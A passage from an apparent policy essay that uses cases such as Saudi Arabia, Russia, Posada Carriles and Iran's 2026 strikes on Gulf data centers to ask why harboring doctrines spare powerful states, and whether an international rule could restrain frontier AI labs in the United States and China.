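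Saudi cooperation improved after al Qaeda bombed Riyadh in May 2003. The government closed suspect charities and cut official support for religious activity abroad. Years later, Byman wrote in *The U.S.-Saudi Arabia counterterrorism relationship* that Saudi Arabia, though a close partner against terrorism, still supported preachers and organizations that made radicalization worse.

Families of 9/11 victims sued Saudi Arabia in 2003. Foreign states are normally immune in American courts, and the older terrorism exception applies only to governments the United States has listed as sponsors of terrorism. It has never listed Saudi Arabia, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Denies Saudi Arabia's Motion to Dismiss 9/11 Claims* explains. In 2016 Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act over President Obama's veto. The law lets people sue any foreign state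 over a terrorist attack in the United States if the state, or its employees in the course of their work, helped cause the attack through a wrongful act that went beyond negligence.

In August 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed the families' case, *In re Terrorist Attacks on September 11, 2001*, to go ahead (Daniels, 2025). The case depends on the actions of two Saudi employees in California. Omar al-Bayoumi, officially a civil servant sent abroad to study, helped two of the hijackers find an apartment in San Diego and guaranteed their lease. Investigators later searched his home and found a drawing of an airplane with equations about its flight path. Fahad al-Thumairy, an imam with diplomatic status, met the two hijackers soon after they landed and spoke repeatedly with Bayoumi by phone.

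Saudi Arabia called the meetings coincidences and suggested that the drawing might be a son's schoolwork. Daniels found it more likely than not that the men's employment had some connection with helping the hijackers. He also thought the families had overreached in places, such as in claiming that other Saudi visitors the pair allegedly hosted were "advance teams" sent to support the hijackers. His finding decides only whether the court may hear the case, and the families must still prove their case at trial. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission had seen no credible evidence that Bayoumi knowingly helped extremists. Three appeals judges heard Saudi Arabia's challenge on 7 October 2026 and did not say when they would rule, according to *Federal appeals judges don't reveal how they'll rule on Saudi Arabia's effort* (Neumeister, 2026).

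If the families win, they will have proved a closer connection to the plot than anyone has proved against the Taliban. But that connection would involve two employees and might not extend to the rulers who sent them, and the penalty would be financial.

### Russia and the terrorism list

In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. A Dutch court later convicted three men and found that Russia had overall control of the separatists in the area. Overall control is the standard the Yugoslavia tribunal used in the *Tadić* case. The United States did not put Russia on its list of terrorism sponsors.

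Pressure to list Russia as a state sponsor of terrorism grew after its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky repeatedly asked for the listing, and the Senate urged it in a non-binding resolution in July. Members of both houses then introduced bills to list Russia by statute, without waiting for the secretary of state, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *How Congress Should Designate Russia a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2022). House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called a listing "long overdue", the Kennan Institute noted.

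In September, President Biden refused to list Russia as a state sponsor of terrorism. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the White House said a listing could have "unintended consequences" and weaken American support for Ukraine in negotiations. A State Department spokesman preferred "more targeted approaches" and cited the worries of humanitarian organizations, according to the Ukrainian World Congress' *US State Department* (2022). The Crisis Group's *Why the U.S. Should Not Designate Russia as a State Sponsor* (2022) also judged that the drawbacks would greatly outweigh the benefits. These objections were all about the consequences of a listing, and nobody in the administration argued that Russia was innocent.

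The United States punished Russia by freezing its central bank's reserves and arming Ukraine. But Biden would not send American troops to fight Russia, because he thought that would mean a third world war. The case is an imperfect test of harboring, since by 2022 the main complaint was about Russia's own army.

### Posada Carriles in the United States

On 6 October 1976 a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner off Barbados and killed all 73 people aboard. Venezuela charged Luis Posada Carriles, a Cuban exile who had worked for the CIA and become a Venezuelan citizen. He denied the charge and escaped from a Venezuelan prison in 1985. In 1998 he told *The New York Times* that he had organized bombings at Havana hotels, one of which killed an Italian tourist, but he later retracted the statement.

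Posada entered the United States in 2005, and Venezuela asked for his extradition. An American immigration judge barred his deportation to Venezuela or Cuba because he might face torture there. The United States instead prosecuted him for lying to immigration officials, partly about the Havana bombings. A Texas jury acquitted him in 2011, and he lived in Miami until his death in 2018.

This case fits the harboring argument uncomfortably well. The bombing was a grave wrong. The US government knew who Posada was, and its own lawyers had described him in court as an admitted mastermind of terrorist plots. It had him in custody, so it was clearly able to act, but it turned down a formal request.

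The risk of torture was a good reason not to extradite him, because international law forbids sending anyone to face it. But the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against aircraft, requires a government that doesn't extradite a suspect to submit the case to its own prosecutors, and the United States never charged him over the airliner. The United States could also have pointed out that he was 77 and that nobody had shown he was running attacks from Florida. That distinguishes him from bin Laden, though Bush's original sentence made no exception for terrorists who were no longer active. Cuba and Venezuela protested but could do little else.

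### Four explanations

The host's side of the calculation was whether to give up the group. The government making the threat also has to decide whether to carry it out, and it has reason to do so when

q × B > R + L

Here q is the estimate, by the state considering punishment, of the probability that the host is guilty. B is what that state would gain by punishing a guilty host, R is the harm the host could do in return, and L is the value of the trade and cooperation the punishing state would lose. Weak evidence lowers q. The host's nuclear weapons raise R, while economic dependence on the host and alliance with it raise L.

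| Host | Nuclear weapons | What the accuser needed from it | Allied with the accuser? | Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001 | No | Almost nothing | No | Strong on shelter, weak on the plot | Overthrown |
| Iraq, 2003 | No | Little | No | Weak on al Qaeda | Overthrown, mainly on other grounds |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Yes | Supply routes and intelligence | Yes, uneasily | Strong on the Taliban's sanctuary | Aid, later suspended |
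| Saudi Arabia | No | Oil and diplomatic help | Yes | Strong on private donors, disputed on officials | Quiet diplomacy, then lawsuits |
| Russia, 2022 | Yes | Restraint, and room to negotiate | No | Strong on the separatists | Sanctions but no listing |
| United States, accused by Venezuela | Yes | A market for its oil | No | Strong on Posada's presence, untested on the airliner | Protests |

Nuclear weapons cannot be the whole explanation, because Saudi Arabia has none. They also don't prevent every attack. Pakistan has them, but American commandos still raided Abbottabad, and India bombed the country in 2025. Nuclear weapons seem to protect a government more than its territory, since no country has tried to overthrow a nuclear-armed government for harboring terrorists.

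Economic dependence and alliance could each explain why Saudi Arabia and Pakistan escaped the doctrine, but the two explanations are hard to separate because the United States wanted both countries as allies largely for what they could supply. Neither explains why Russia escaped it. An alliance also protects a country only from its own allies, as Israel's strike on Qatar, a U.S. ally, showed.

Governments would most like to say that they spared strong states because the evidence against them was weaker, and this explanation is partly convincing. In 2001 the Saudi government, unlike the Taliban, was not openly sheltering al Qaeda's leaders. After al Qaeda attacked the USS *Cole* in October 2000, White House staff drafted an ultimatum that threatened force against the Taliban themselves, but President Clinton never sent it. He told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that he could not responsibly invade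 a country on the CIA's "preliminary judgment", and that with a definite answer he would have given the Taliban an ultimatum of one to three days.

Yet the CIA director, George Tenet, was surprised to learn that the White House had been waiting for his verdict. He thought he had laid out what was knowable early on, and said that the evidence hardly changed until after September 2001. The required standard of proof therefore depended partly on how much anyone wanted to act, and it was much lower for Iraq. The alliance may also have affected the evidence itself. If the FBI avoided investigating Saudis because they came from an allied country, American policy caused some of the weakness in the case against Saudi Arabia.

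How much the United States stood to lose by punishing a host seems to explain the pattern better than the host's guilt does, though six cases are too few to settle the matter. Having little to lose was not enough by itself to make it act. The Taliban were just as weak after the bombing of the USS *Cole* as they were a year later, but the United States invaded only after the September 11 attacks, when almost 3,000 deaths gave an American president far more to gain by removing them.

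### Unjust, ineffective or limited?

The Taliban are not innocent just because stronger states escaped punishment for similar conduct. It is also sometimes reasonable to weigh the harm that punishment would cause. A war with Russia over its proxies could have killed far more people than the proxies had.

It was unjust to call this a principle. Bush promised to make no distinction between terrorists and their hosts, but the United States treated hosts very differently depending on whether it could punish them without serious harm to itself. It also exempted itself. The families of the people killed on the Cuban airliner had as strong a claim to justice as the families in New York, and they got much less. The 2016 law reduces this unfairness a little, because a court can hear a claim against an ally even if the State Department would rather it didn't. But the law covers only attacks in the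 United States, and Obama vetoed it partly because other countries might allow similar suits against Americans.

The doctrine had limited success. It removed the Taliban and helped win over Pakistan for a while. But because it was applied selectively, other governments could conclude that the way to be safe was to get nuclear weapons or become indispensable. North Korea drew roughly the first conclusion in 2011, when it said that Libya had been wrong to give up its weapons program.

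### Where the labs and the chips are

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, the two countries that are hardest to punish. The United States leads, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, while China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other strong developers. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

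Computing power is at least as concentrated. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by the research institute Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance it counted and China about 15 percent, which leaves roughly 10 percent for everyone else. These shares are rough, because the study covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose their chips. The shares may also have shifted since. In May 2025 Trump announced plans for large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. One of them, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

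All four factors would protect both countries from a harboring rule for AI. Both have nuclear weapons, and much of the world depends on each for trade. American allies also rely on the United States for their defense and for the best AI models. Evidence that a lab is dangerous would be harder to agree on than the evidence against al Qaeda was. Saudi Arabia had fewer protections than either country and still escaped the post-9/11 doctrine.

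Only China has serious leverage over the United States, and only the United States has serious leverage over China. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need for magnets and electronics. The United States was already limiting China's access to advanced chips. That autumn the two governments agreed to a truce, and each suspended some of its restrictions. Economic pressure led them to bargain as equals, but neither could have used it to close the other's leading AI labs.

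In theory, a large enough fear could lead a state to attack despite these consequences. If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American training run would kill everyone in China, B would be as large as any retaliation they could suffer, and they might attack. This is the reasoning behind MAIM. But q matters too. A government that thinks a disaster is merely possible would risk near-certain war to prevent it, and an attack on one data center might only delay the project. Unless a rival is nearly certain of disaster, the United States and China are probably as safe from punishment as Russia was.

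### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers

Smaller hosts are much more exposed. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged that morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike, while an Iranian news agency said Iran had hit the site on purpose. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts and flooding from the fire suppression systems. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

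On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the facilities of 18 companies, which they accused of supplying the data used to assassinate Iranians. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) gives the list:

- **Technology and AI:** Apple, Cisco, Dell, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir, Spire Solution and the Emirati company G42
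- **Other businesses:** Boeing, General Electric, JP Morgan and Tesla

A drone struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain on 1 April, according to press reports cited in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026). The next day Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's site in Bahrain and an Oracle site in Dubai to disable "the terror machine". Nobody could immediately verify the claims.

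The list shows that the attacks had little to do with dangerous AI. It includes a bank and an aircraft maker but omits OpenAI and Anthropic, although the American military was using Anthropic's Claude for intelligence work during the war. It also omits Amazon, whose buildings Iran had already hit. Kahn reports that Iran said in March it had attacked the data centers to find out what role they played in "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these sites, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten off investors and make ordinary people feel the war. Georgia Tech adds that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries, so the data centers may just have been easy to hit.

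The strikes were therefore wartime attacks on an enemy's partners. Iran did not accuse the Emirates of tolerating a reckless lab or ask them to stop a training run, and there is no sign that anyone was training frontier models in these buildings. The case cannot show whether a host would give up a dangerous project under threat.

The Iranian strikes are better evidence about who bears the risk. Iran could not easily bomb a data center in Virginia, so it hit American companies within its range, in the Emirates and Bahrain. Both countries were close partners of the United States, and Bahrain hosts an American naval headquarters, but these ties did not protect them and probably made them more attractive targets. A smaller country that hosts a foreign lab could likewise suffer for a project whose owners and main beneficiaries live elsewhere.

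The strikes also showed a limit of bombing as a remedy. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centers outside the region, and much of that work can move easily. A large training run would be harder to move because it needs thousands of chips in one place, but a lab that had copied its model to another country could resume training there.

### A rule the two powers impose on others

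Even if nobody can coerce the United States or China, the two could agree on a rule and enforce it together, as the MIRI draft proposes. Very few countries could resist both, and it would be harder to accuse either power of using the rule against the other's friends.

But a rule that bound only other countries would cover about a tenth of the computing power, by Epoch's count. The two governments could promise to limit their own labs later, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and more than half a century later all five still have them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested its bombs, sued over that promise, but the World Court dismissed the cases in 2016 without ruling on whether anyone had broken it.

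Arms control between the superpowers has a better record. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. No third country forced them to comply. Each did so because it wanted the other's missiles gone and could verify their destruction. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Similarly, a limit on AI would probably hold as long as each government feared the other's labs more than it wanted its own to get ahead. It would be harder to verify, because AI models, unlike missiles, can be copied onto a disk.

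Other countries could add some pressure by accepting inspections and limits only while the United States and China accepted them too, with their duties lapsing if either turned inspectors away. A country with no large data centers would be giving up too little under those limits for its threat to withdraw to worry anyone. The Gulf states might soon have more to bargain with. Brookings warns that if American companies come to depend on data centers abroad, the host governments could gain leverage over American decisions that would be hard to undo. That leverage is a security risk for Washington, but it is also one of the few ways a smaller country could make the United States keep its side of an agreement.
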